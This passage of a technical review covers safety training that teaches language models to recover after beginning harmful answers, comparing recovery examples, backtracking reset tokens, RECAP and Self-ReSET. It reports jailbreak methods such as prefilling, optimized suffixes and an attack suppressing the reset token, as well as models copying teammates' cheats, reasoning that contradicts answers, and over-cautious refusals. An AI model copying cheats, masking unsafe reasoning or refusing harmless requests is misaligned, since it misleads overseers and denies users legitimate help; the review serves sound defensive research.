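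Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time, which shows that an agent can see a prohibited action succeed without repeating it. But the runs covered only one kind of task and one kind of prohibited action, and earlier work that Vaid cites found that the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

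### Actions that can't be undone

If a model stops partway through a set of harmful instructions, the reader never gets the rest. But an agent can do all of the harm in a single action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. In that case, a higher return probability ρ prevents less harm.

Suppose each unsafe action has a chance q of causing permanent harm. If it doesn't, the agent returns to safe behavior with probability ρ and otherwise takes another unsafe action. Let P be the chance that a deviation eventually causes permanent harm. Then

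P = q + (1 − q)(1 − ρ)P,

which gives

P = q / (q + ρ(1 − q)).

| Chance that an unsafe action is irreversible (q) | P with ρ = 5% | P with ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising ρ from 5% to 50% prevents nearly 90% of the permanent harm if 1% of unsafe actions are irreversible. It prevents less than a third if half are irreversible, and none if all are. The calculation ignores the end of the run. Including it would slightly lower the figures for ρ = 5%.

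The difference between agents and text is one of degree. A response that reveals a password belongs in the bottom row, and an agent that edits files with complete backups belongs near the top. But as developers give agents access to email, payments and live systems, more of the agents' mistakes belong near the bottom. Some actions look reversible but aren't. In the quarterly report scenario, the assistant could withdraw the consultant's access, but the consultant might already have copied the file.

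An agent may also not know that its actions have real effects. UK AISI reported in 2026 that an agent had taken sustained action in the real world during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability. AISI could not yet determine when the agent realized its actions were real, or how strongly it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful with irreversible actions.

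BLINDSPOT marks each tool as reversible or irreversible, and considers restoring an earlier state only for reversible actions. For irreversible ones, the system can block the action, limit its scope or ask for approval beforehand. Asif and colleagues recommend the least restrictive option that prevents the harm. In the quarterly-report scenario, the assistant could check for a valid approval before sending the file, so it could still share the report once a manager had agreed.

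## Training models to recover from harmful openings written in advance

Ordinary refusal data rarely include examples of a model abandoning a harmful answer it has already begun. Developers can add such examples by writing a harmful opening, placing it in the prefix, and training the model on what should follow. Researchers have trained models to imitate refusals after the opening, to produce a special token that discards the harmful text, and, through reinforcement learning, to reach a safe final answer. All three methods can make a model much more likely to recover. But developers choose the openings, which may not resemble those the model would write itself.

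### Refusals that start in the middle of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues trained a model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each has a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a complete refusal. In one example, the answer to a request for bomb-making instructions switches partway into "Step 1" to "I cannot fulfill your request", so the text isn't coherent English.

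The researchers collected 256 harmful requests. The aligned version of Llama-2-7B wrote the refusals, and a copy that they had fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers. They then trained the aligned model further to minimize

α × E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ],

where E is an average over the examples, x is the harmful request, h₁ … hₖ are the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and r is the refusal. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the aligned model's original response to it, so this term keeps the model's ordinary behavior in place. The weight α was 0.2.

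Half of the time, the length of the harmful opening, k, was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, k was a whole number from 1 to 100, chosen uniformly at random. Each batch of 80 examples included 16 harmful requests, so about 8 examples (10%) contained a harmful opening. Ten passes through the 256 harmful requests took only 160 training steps.

The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded before and after this training.

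| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The optimized suffix comes from an algorithm called GCG, which searches for a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase. In the last row, the attacker samples answers under dozens of settings and keeps the most harmful one.

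Training helped most against harmful openings, which the training examples included. It reduced the success rate of a 5-token opening by more than 90%, but reduced the success rate of the suffix attack on the same requests by only half. No training example contained such a suffix, and the suffix is still in the model's prompt at the point where it could stop answering. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the figures leave out milder violations.

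The training reduced helpfulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This test doesn't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

Further training can undo the improvement. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. But these tests used no harmful opening, so they measured ordinary refusals. A little harmless fine-tuning removed most of the ability of the recovery-trained Gemma model described earlier to refuse in the middle of an answer.

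Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data, so they added the recovery examples to a finished model. They expect that including such examples in the original safety training would work better.

### Why the harmful opening must stay out of the loss

The loss in these experiments scores only the refusal. The model reads the harmful opening as part of the prefix but receives no training signal for writing it, an arrangement usually called masking. If the loss covered the whole text instead, it would split into two parts:

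−log π(h₁ … hₖ, r | x) = −log π(h₁ … hₖ | x) − log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ).

Minimizing the first part on the right makes the harmful opening more probable. Half of the examples for harmful requests contain such an opening, so a model that fit them perfectly would begin a harmful answer to half of harmful requests. The openings average about 50 tokens, so the model would write an average of about 25 harmful tokens per harmful request.

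A model trained without masking would also be slow to stop producing harmful text. Of every 96 training examples with harmful openings at least five tokens long, one switches to the refusal after the fifth token and 95 continue with harmful text, so the model would learn a return probability ρ of about 1% at that point. With masking, the 95 harmful continuations contribute nothing to the loss. Every remaining target at that point is a refusal, so training pushes ρ toward 100%.

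DAgger treats the learner's mistakes in the same way, using them as states to learn from but never as actions to imitate.

Masking also prevents recovery examples from directly teaching a model to avoid harmful openings. The ordinary refusals, with k = 0, have to teach that. In the earlier toy model with two decisions, these refusals lower q, the chance of opening harmfully, while the recovery examples raise r, the chance of returning to safety.

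### A token that discards the response

When a model refuses after a harmful opening, the opening remains in the response. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it with a reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. After writing this token, the model begins a new response, and software later deletes everything up to and including the token. Until then, the abandoned text stays in the prefix and may help the model recognize what to avoid.

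The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, starting from base versions without safety training. Their safety data contained 1,367 prompts, each with a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. For the supervised stage, they cut y⁻ at random points until a safety classifier judged the piece unsafe. This gave the model enough text to recognize the problem without making it wait for the end of the answer. The loss was

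−log π(reset, y⁺ | x, unsafe opening) − log π(y⁺ | x).

Apart from the reset token, this closely resembles the loss that Qi and colleagues used, and it masks the opening for the same reason.

The DPO stage used two kinds of preference pairs. In the first, the chosen response was an unsafe opening followed by a reset and the safe response, and the rejected response was the complete unsafe response. The second discouraged needless resets. Its chosen response was the complete safe response, and its rejected response began safely, then reset and became unsafe.

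DPO needs no explicit mask here. Its loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, each measured relative to a reference model. Both responses in a pair share the same opening, so the opening's contribution cancels. As a result, neither kind of pair directly penalizes an unsafe opening.

The table gives results on 1,033 harmful prompts.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
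|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, ordinary supervised training and DPO | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe responses, backtracking, supervised stage only | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe responses, backtracking, both stages | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Responses with a reset, supervised stage only | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Responses with a reset, both stages | 60.6% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit came with DPO, because the models hardly ever used the token before DPO training. Scores on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly for Gemma and rose slightly for Llama.

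After DPO, resets were much more common than unsafe responses had been in the ordinarily trained models, so many resets must have followed either safe text or unsafe openings that an ordinarily trained model would not have written. Both seem possible. In one example, the Llama model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. In another, it began with "Sure," and then reset. The model also sometimes failed to reset when it should have, as when it wrote a long threatening message to an actor.

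The results above come from always choosing the most probable token. With ordinary random sampling, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for the ordinarily trained Llama model, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for the backtracking version. Random sampling produces more slips, so we would expect this smaller increase if the backtracking model often recovers from them.

Backtracking also helped against attacks. Prefilling a compliant phrase succeeded against the ordinary Llama model 85.0% of the time and against the backtracking model 2.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack that searched for a suffix that would both bring out a harmful answer and suppress the reset token at every position. It succeeded against the backtracking model 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary model.

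AutoDAN, an attack that produces long role-playing prompts, still succeeded 37.0% of the time, even though the Llama model reset in 84.5% of its responses. These figures add up to 121.5%, so the model reset and still gave a harmful answer in at least 21.5% of cases. A reset gives the model another chance to respond safely, but the misleading prompt is still in the prefix.

### What a reset can and can't undo

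The software deletes the abandoned text only when generation is complete. Many services show users each token as the model writes it, so a user may have read or copied the unsafe text before the reset, and deleting it later does not undo the harm. To prevent this, the service would have to hold back the response until the model had finished.

If the unsafe text never reaches anyone, the reset lowers the recoverability u as well as raising ρ, because an expert who took over in time could avoid the cost entirely. But a reset cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent. It also does little on a downloaded model, whose user can read the abandoned text or block the reset token. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot manipulate the token's probability, which is reasonable only for a model behind a company's interface.

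On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first token of the final response by an average of one second and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. The one-second average understates the wait on a service that never shows abandoned text, because the model can discard any token until the response is finished. On ordinary prompts, the models rarely reset and speed hardly changed.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by lowering the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5, which divides the odds of a reset by about 150, removed most of the slowdown while safety stayed about the same. This suggests the model was less certain about many needless resets than about the useful ones. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe responses.

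### Rewarding recovery from flawed reasoning

Recovery examples and backtracking both show the model what to write after a harmful opening, while reinforcement learning needs only a judge that can recognize a good final answer. Peng and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to follow whatever line of thought they are given, and used reinforcement learning to train models to abandon a bad one. They call the method RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling). They posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

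The main training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the researchers placed 500 words of flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning trace.

- For harmful requests, a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model wrote five reasoning traces. The researchers kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe, or the least safe one if it flagged none.
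- For harmless requests, they first trained a copy of that model to be too cautious, then used its reasons for refusing.

The math problems had no such openings.

The model being trained writes 16 continuations for each prompt, and judges score the final answers. The algorithm, called DAPO, then compares each score Rᵢ with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (their standard deviation).

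Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations recover and score 1, while the other 12 follow the unsafe reasoning and score 0. Each recovery gets A = +1.73 and each failure gets A = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the recoveries more probable and those in the failures less probable.

These updates apply only to tokens after the opening, because the model did not generate the flawed words and should not be rewarded or penalized for them. In the simplest case, the updates to the opening would cancel anyway, since all 16 continuations share it and their values of A add up to zero. But DAPO also limits how far each token's probability can move, using a ratio that assumes an earlier version of the model wrote the token. That assumption is false when another model wrote the opening, so it is safer to skip the opening explicitly.

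The openings also strengthen the weak training signal for recovery. In the toy model, that signal is proportional to q. An unsafe opening in effect sets q to 1, which makes the signal a thousand times as large as when q is 0.1%.

The method works only if the model already recovers sometimes. If all 16 continuations fail, they score the same and the algorithm discards the prompt. If each continuation had a 0.1% chance of recovering, only 1.6% of groups would contain a success. Peng and colleagues didn't have this problem because their models already gave safe answers after nearly half of the unsafe openings used for testing. Models that almost never recover would probably need to be trained on supervised examples first.

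### Results on harmful, disguised and harmless requests

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with DAPO, which used the same prompts without the flawed openings. They trained two DeepSeek-distilled models, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered safely and of harmless requests answered helpfully.

| Test | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
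| StrongREJECT | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe openings | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress (disguised requests) | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest (harmless) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Fortress (harmless) | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

The paper summarizes these gains as average relative changes of 12.3% on harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness. Almost all of the 12.3% comes from the test with unsafe openings, since plain DAPO already handled direct requests well. The average gain was about 15 percentage points on jailbreaks and about 6 on harmless requests. Math scores did not suffer, and responses were about as long as before.

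The jailbreak results are the most encouraging because those tests used no prefilled text. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the model trained with plain DAPO. In one Fortress prompt, the user wrote the name of a restricted gun part in circled letters. Both models decoded the words, but only the RECAP model's reasoning then addressed whether to help.

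RECAP also protected the 8B model when the researchers replaced its entire reasoning trace with unsafe reasoning and had it write only the final answer. After RECAP, 98.1% of its answers were safe, compared with 70.3% after plain DAPO. A Qwen3-4B model did about equally well whether a Qwen or a Llama model had written the training openings.

In a direct comparison on the 8B model, backtracking gave safe answers to 67.5% of requests with unsafe openings, compared with 98.7% for RECAP. Plain DAPO also did better than backtracking. This is weak evidence against the reset token itself, because backtracking used supervised training and DPO, while RECAP and DAPO used reinforcement learning.

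### How many openings, and how long

In a separate experiment on the 8B model, Peng and colleagues left out the math problems, added openings only to harmful requests, and varied the share of those requests that had one.

| Share with an opening | Safe after unsafe openings | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 |
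| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 |

Recovery from unsafe openings kept improving as more of the harmful requests in training were given one, but the WildJailbreak score fell when all of them were. Peng and colleagues suggest that such a model is never trained to start safely on its own. They chose 50%, the proportion Qi and colleagues used.

Longer openings helped up to 500 words. Safety on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9% with 100-word openings to 83.7% with 500-word openings. At 700 words, safety fell to 80.6% and helpfulness on XSTest dropped to 86.8%. If the experiments on share and length both used the paper's usual settings, the run with a 50% share and the run with 500-word openings had the same setup, yet their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.5 points, so smaller differences may be noise.

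The clearest result came from replacing the unsafe openings with safe ones. After that training, only 33.9% of the model's answers on WildJailbreak were safe, compared with 63.4% after training without openings and 89.5% after training with unsafe ones. When the opening is already safe, the model can get a high score just by continuing it. RECAP therefore helps because the model has to change direction, not simply because it is trained on more reasoning about safety.

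### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP scores only the final answer, so a model can earn full reward by reasoning toward a harmful answer and refusing only at the end. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this often happens. They trained 8B and 14B DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models with RECAP on a different set of 2,000 prompts. After unsafe openings, about 99% of both models' final answers were safe, but only 57.8% of the 8B model's reasoning traces and 70.9% of the 14B model's contained a sentence identifying the harm as a reason to stop or redirect.

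Some of the other traces were harmless too, since reasoning can be safe without mentioning the problem. Even when those traces are counted as safe, the reasoning and the answer did not match in 29% of the 8B model's responses and 19% of the 14B model's. Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch deceptive safety alignment, though their measure does not require an intention to deceive. Refusing only in the answer may be enough if the trace stays hidden, but not in a model that anyone can download, because its users can read the trace.

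Their experiments also showed much less benefit from the openings themselves. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers with and without openings in training.

| Model and test | Without openings | With openings |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsafe openings | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| 14B, unsafe openings | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| 8B, ordinary harmful requests | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 14B, ordinary harmful requests | 96.6 | 96.6 |

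Only the 14B model improved, and only on the test that resembled its training. Several things may explain why these results differ from Peng and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues used openings of little more than 100 tokens instead of 500 words, and 4 continuations per prompt instead of 16. They also updated only a small set of added parameters. The scores without openings left little room for improvement, and this experiment did not include WildJailbreak, where RECAP had helped most. Still, reinforcement learning without prepared openings can evidently produce a good deal of recovery in some models.

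Zhou and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning as well. Half of the reward depends on the final answer, and half on how safe the reasoning trace is and how early it recognizes the harm, so a model gets more reward for leaving the unsafe path sooner. After unsafe openings, the share of traces that recognized the harm rose to 75.1% for the 8B model and 77.0% for the 14B model, while the share of safe final answers fell by 2 to 3 points. A model trained this way may learn to write reassuring sentences that have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

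### Openings that the designer chooses

Imitation-learning theory explains why these methods help and suggests where they should fail. Adding harmful openings to the training data extends the guarantee for behavior cloning to similar openings, but adding more of them does not extend it to new kinds. DAgger avoids this problem because it trains on states that the learner reaches in its own runs.

Whether this training works beyond the openings it used has to be tested. The transfer can be considerable. A Gemma model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens still refused about half of harmful requests when the openings were 500 tokens long, and RECAP helped against jailbreaks that were not used in training. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, H-CoT, an attack on the model's reasoning, still got harmful answers from the RECAP models about half of the time.

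In the backtracking results, after supervised training alone, the Llama model often recovered from openings that someone else supplied but almost never from its own. It reset in 66.7% of the responses that began with a prefilled compliant phrase. When it answered harmful prompts without a prefill, 4.8% of its responses were unsafe, but it reset in only 0.2%. This may be partly because the model wrote unsafe answers mainly when it did not recognize the request as harmful, which would also make a reset less likely. The gap was not permanent, because DPO then made resets far more common.

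The designer's choice also leaves out mild deviations. Zhang and colleagues used an opening only if a classifier judged it unsafe, and the harmful requests in all three methods were objectionable from the start. No training set was built around cases like the car-theft answer, where the request is permitted but one sentence goes too far. In such cases, the best continuation returns to general advice, but recovery examples teach the model to refuse. RECAP's harmless requests don't cover these cases either, because their openings are too cautious rather than too specific.

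Prepared openings can also go out of date during training, because the mistakes a model still makes change as it becomes safer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed openings therefore cover only a narrow part of a model's own errors, and they collect new openings from the model as it trains.

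## Training models on their own unsafe outputs

A developer can let the model make its own mistakes during training and practice recovering from them, instead of writing harmful openings in advance. DAgger does this with the help of an expert. Safety training needs a way to detect the mistake and a way to judge what the model does next. Self-ReSET uses classifiers for both. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token written by the model being trained. For agents that practice in a simulator, the eventual outcome can provide the training signal.

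### Self-ReSET step by step

Zhang and colleagues applied Self-ReSET to three reasoning models: DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B, DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B and Qwen3-8B. The training set had 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, all stated directly, without jailbreaks.

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current model writes 16 reasoning traces with answers.
2. A streaming guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token in each trace according to whether the trace is still safe at that point. Two flagged tokens in a row make the trace unsafe.
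3. Software cuts an unsafe trace at the first flagged token and stores the prompt and this prefix in a buffer. The buffer holds 256 prefixes. When it is full, each new prefix pushes out the oldest one.
4. Later training steps take their starting points from the buffer and return to ordinary prompts only when it is empty.
5. The current model writes 16 continuations from each stored prefix.
6. Another guard model checks the final answers. An answer to a harmful request scores 1 if it is safe. An answer to a harmless request scores 1 if it is safe and not a refusal. All other answers score 0.
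7. DAPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RECAP also uses, updates the model on these scores.

DAPO also trains on the ordinary runs from the first step. Continuations that started from the buffer never go back into it, which prevents errors from compounding.

The share of training devoted to recovery depends on how many traces the guard flags, whereas RECAP fixes this share in advance. One step on ordinary prompts produces 1,024 traces. If the guard flags a tenth of them, the buffer gains about 100 prefixes, enough for one or two steps of recovery training (assuming each prefix leaves the buffer after use). As the model becomes safer, the guard flags fewer traces, so more of the training starts from ordinary prompts.

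### A reward in place of the expert's action

Self-ReSET follows the same loop as DAgger, but replaces the expert.

| DAgger | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|
| Run the current policy and record the states it visits | Sample reasoning from the current model and keep the prefixes that the guard flags |
| Ask the expert for the right action in each state | Let the model try 16 continuations and score the final answers |
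| Keep all earlier data | Keep only the latest 256 prefixes |
| Train on the expert's actions with supervised learning | Train on the scored continuations with reinforcement learning |

Self-ReSET, like RECAP, needs a model that already recovers some of the time, because a reward can only select among continuations the model has written itself. Learning from an expert doesn't have this limit, since the expert's actions show the learner what to do even if it would never have tried them.

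With a reward, an expert also does not have to write a good continuation for every strange prefix, and the model can learn to recover in its own words. But DAgger's linear bound does not apply here, because it concerns disagreements with an expert's actions. DAgger's guarantee also relies on keeping old data. With a small buffer, a model could forget how to recover from mistakes it has stopped making.

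### Results on three models

The table gives the percentage of safe responses on two sets of jailbreak prompts and the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. Plain reinforcement learning means DAPO without unsafe prefixes.

| Model and test | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
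| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen 7B, Fortress | 49.6 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| Llama 8B, Fortress | 48.0 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Fortress | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 7B, XSTest | 91.2 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama 8B, XSTest | 96.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 98.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

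Self-ReSET had the highest score on all four jailbreak tests for all three models, and math scores stayed close to their original level. Zhang and colleagues used different judges for these tests than for training, so the models had not simply learned to satisfy the training judge.

Self-ReSET did not score best on every benchmark. On HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, the Qwen 7B model trained with it gave safe responses 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% after plain reinforcement learning. Supervised training on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 worked examples of safe reasoning, reached 92.4%, although that model answered only 73.6% of the XSTest requests. Llama 8B also did slightly worse on StrongREJECT than with plain reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The gains came mostly on jailbreaks, probably because a trained model usually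 refuses a direct request from the start and so rarely needs to recover.

In one example, a puzzle hides a request for a way to fool a breathalyzer. The original Llama 8B solved the puzzle and explained the method. After Self-ReSET training, the model's reasoning began with some concern, then drifted toward answering because the user might be a student. It then noted that the question looked like a trick, considered the danger, and refused. Similar excuses often preceded harmful answers in the self-jailbreaking experiments, but here the model recovered.

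The comparison with RECAP does not show which part of Self-ReSET helps. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt RECAP themselves because its code was not yet public, and they used the original Qwen 7B to write its harmful openings. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, RECAP raised Qwen 7B's WildJailbreak score by 4.4 points and Llama 8B's by 5.2. Qwen 7B gained less even though the openings came from its own original version, which suggests that the main problem with prepared openings is not that another model wrote them. Self-ReSET's advantage may instead come from refreshing the prefixes during training, or from cutting them at the first flagged token. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would help show which matters.

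### Deeper prefixes and disguised harm

Zhang and colleagues also tested recovery directly by making the models continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of safe outcomes.

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, plain reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
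| Llama 8B, plain reinforcement learning | 52.8 | 35.8 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

After Self-ReSET, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate was stable across depths, but Qwen 7B's fell by almost half between 50 tokens and the whole trace, although the paper describes recovery as stable. The percentages suggest that each model was tested on the same 106 to 131 traces before and after training, so the untrained version probably wrote the prefixes that the paper describes as the model's own. The test may therefore miss the mistakes that a trained model still makes.

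H-CoT, a harder test, pairs a harmful request with reasoning that already treats the request as acceptable, so no single sentence clearly marks the turn toward harm. After Self-ReSET, Qwen 7B gave safe responses 23.5% of the time and Llama 8B 37%, compared with 3% and 10.5% for the best alternatives. This is a large improvement, but the attack still succeeded in most cases.

### What the guard misses

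Self-ReSET can only train on mistakes that the guard detects. Zhang and colleagues compared the guard's judgments with GPT-4o's on 2,935 partial reasoning traces. They emphasize that 94.2% of the traces it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 others, about 35% of all the unsafe traces. Random misses would only slow training, but if the guard consistently misses one kind of harm, examples of that harm will never enter the buffer.

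The 94.2% also depends on the sample, in which almost nine out of ten prefixes were unsafe. The guard flagged 104 of the roughly 340 safe prefixes, or about 30%. If it kept flagging safe and unsafe prefixes at the same rates when only one trace in ten was unsafe, as might happen late in training, about four out of five alarms would be false. The real share is probably lower, since reasoning about jailbreak prompts is unusually hard to classify. False alarms also do limited damage, because the model usually continues safely from a safe prefix, and DAPO skips a group in which every continuation succeeds.

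The guard that labels the reasoning does not affect the reward, so training does not reward the model for making harmful reasoning look harmless. But a reward based only on the final answer allows the mismatch between reasoning and answer that Zhou and colleagues found with RECAP. The guards that label the reasoning and score the answers also belong to the same family, so they may miss the same kinds of harm.

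### A teacher that scores the model's own text

On-policy distillation gives the model, called the student, feedback on every token. The student writes a response, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each prefix in that response. In a common version, training then minimizes

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where π is the student, q is the teacher, and the student wrote all of y. This is called reverse KL. It mainly penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

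In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) trace the motivation for on-policy distillation to DAgger, since the teacher guides the student from prefixes that only the student would write. Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and gives the next instruction a probability of 60% and "But" 1%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 50%. Training then pushes the student toward turning back, even if it would rarely have done so in 16 attempts. This requires comparing the full distributions, but Song and Zheng note that some versions score only the token the student wrote, which discourages a bad token without showing what should replace it.

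The teacher need not be a larger model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose developers had built safety into its initial training, for example by turning very unsafe web pages into refusal dialogues. Later fine-tuning on math problems raised the success rate of attacks by 5.0 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 11.6 points for a model with ordinary safety training. The student also kept most of the general ability that its teacher lacked. The smaller rise is encouraging because a little harmless fine-tuning had removed most of the effect of recovery training in the Gemma experiments, but the tests measured harmful answers overall, not recovery from harmful prefixes.

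In safety work, the teacher is often the same model as the student, with safety instructions added to its prompt. The student learns to behave as if it had those instructions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) judges such instructions by how often they turn an unsafe response into a safe one. This is a useful check on the prompt, but it doesn't test whether the teacher can correct a response that is already partly written.

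A teacher with safety instructions can also be too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a teacher to train a model that accepts images and text, then compared its responses with the original model's. Judges preferred the new responses for safety 64.5% of the time, but for helpfulness only 25.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method related to DAPO, gave 63.8% for safety and 50.7% for helpfulness. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and why people consider them abusive, while the distilled model declined to answer. However, GRPO lowered the score for safe compliance on another test from 95.0 to 51.8, while distillation left that score almost unchanged.

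### When the teacher continues the mistake

A teacher model conditions on the same harmful text as the student, so it may not be able to stop at any prefix, as an ideal expert can. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Teacher Rescue Rate, the share of complete responses that are safe when the student writes the first t tokens of a response to a harmful request and the teacher writes the rest. Early in training, the rate fell steeply as t grew.

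Long student responses therefore give the teacher more chances to provide bad guidance. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses of different maximum lengths, average safety was 80.3% with 32 tokens, 85.1% with 512 and 82.8% with 1,024. They got 86.1% by starting with 128 tokens and allowing 1,024 once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of responses at that length. The rescue rate can rise without the teacher improving, because it also includes prefixes that are still safe, and these become more common as the student learns.

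Choosing which tokens to train on mattered more than length. Liu and colleagues trained only on positions where the teacher's preferred token signaled a turn toward caution, such as "But" where the student would have written "First". Average safety reached 91.2% with about seven such tokens per response and the length schedule, compared with 83.5% for training on every token. Both methods had wrongful refusal rates of 6% to 7%, while the untrained model had almost no wrongful refusals. In Qwen3-32B, the full method raised safety from 74.0% to 99.7% and wrongful refusals from 1.4% to 7.4%.

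In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar problem in mathematics. They trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on problems that the student usually or sometimes failed. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell. They suggest that when a solution already contains a wrong step, the teacher's most likely next token continues the wrong solution, and the student learns to continue it too. The same training raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a bug in the code probably didn't cause the drop.

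The evidence for the decline is weaker than it first appears. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations counted, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to rise or fall. But one used no teacher and another imitated written solutions. The five most comparable configurations alone give a probability of about 6%. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also gives evidence against the decline. It compared the teacher's signal at each token with an estimate of the ideal update and found closer agreement on incorrect solutions than on correct ones.

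It seems likely that both effects exist and that their balance depends on whether the teacher can still recover from the prefix. Developers can test for recovery before training by having the teacher continue the student's unsafe prefixes. A falling KL divergence isn't evidence of recovery, because it also falls when both models continue the harmful text.

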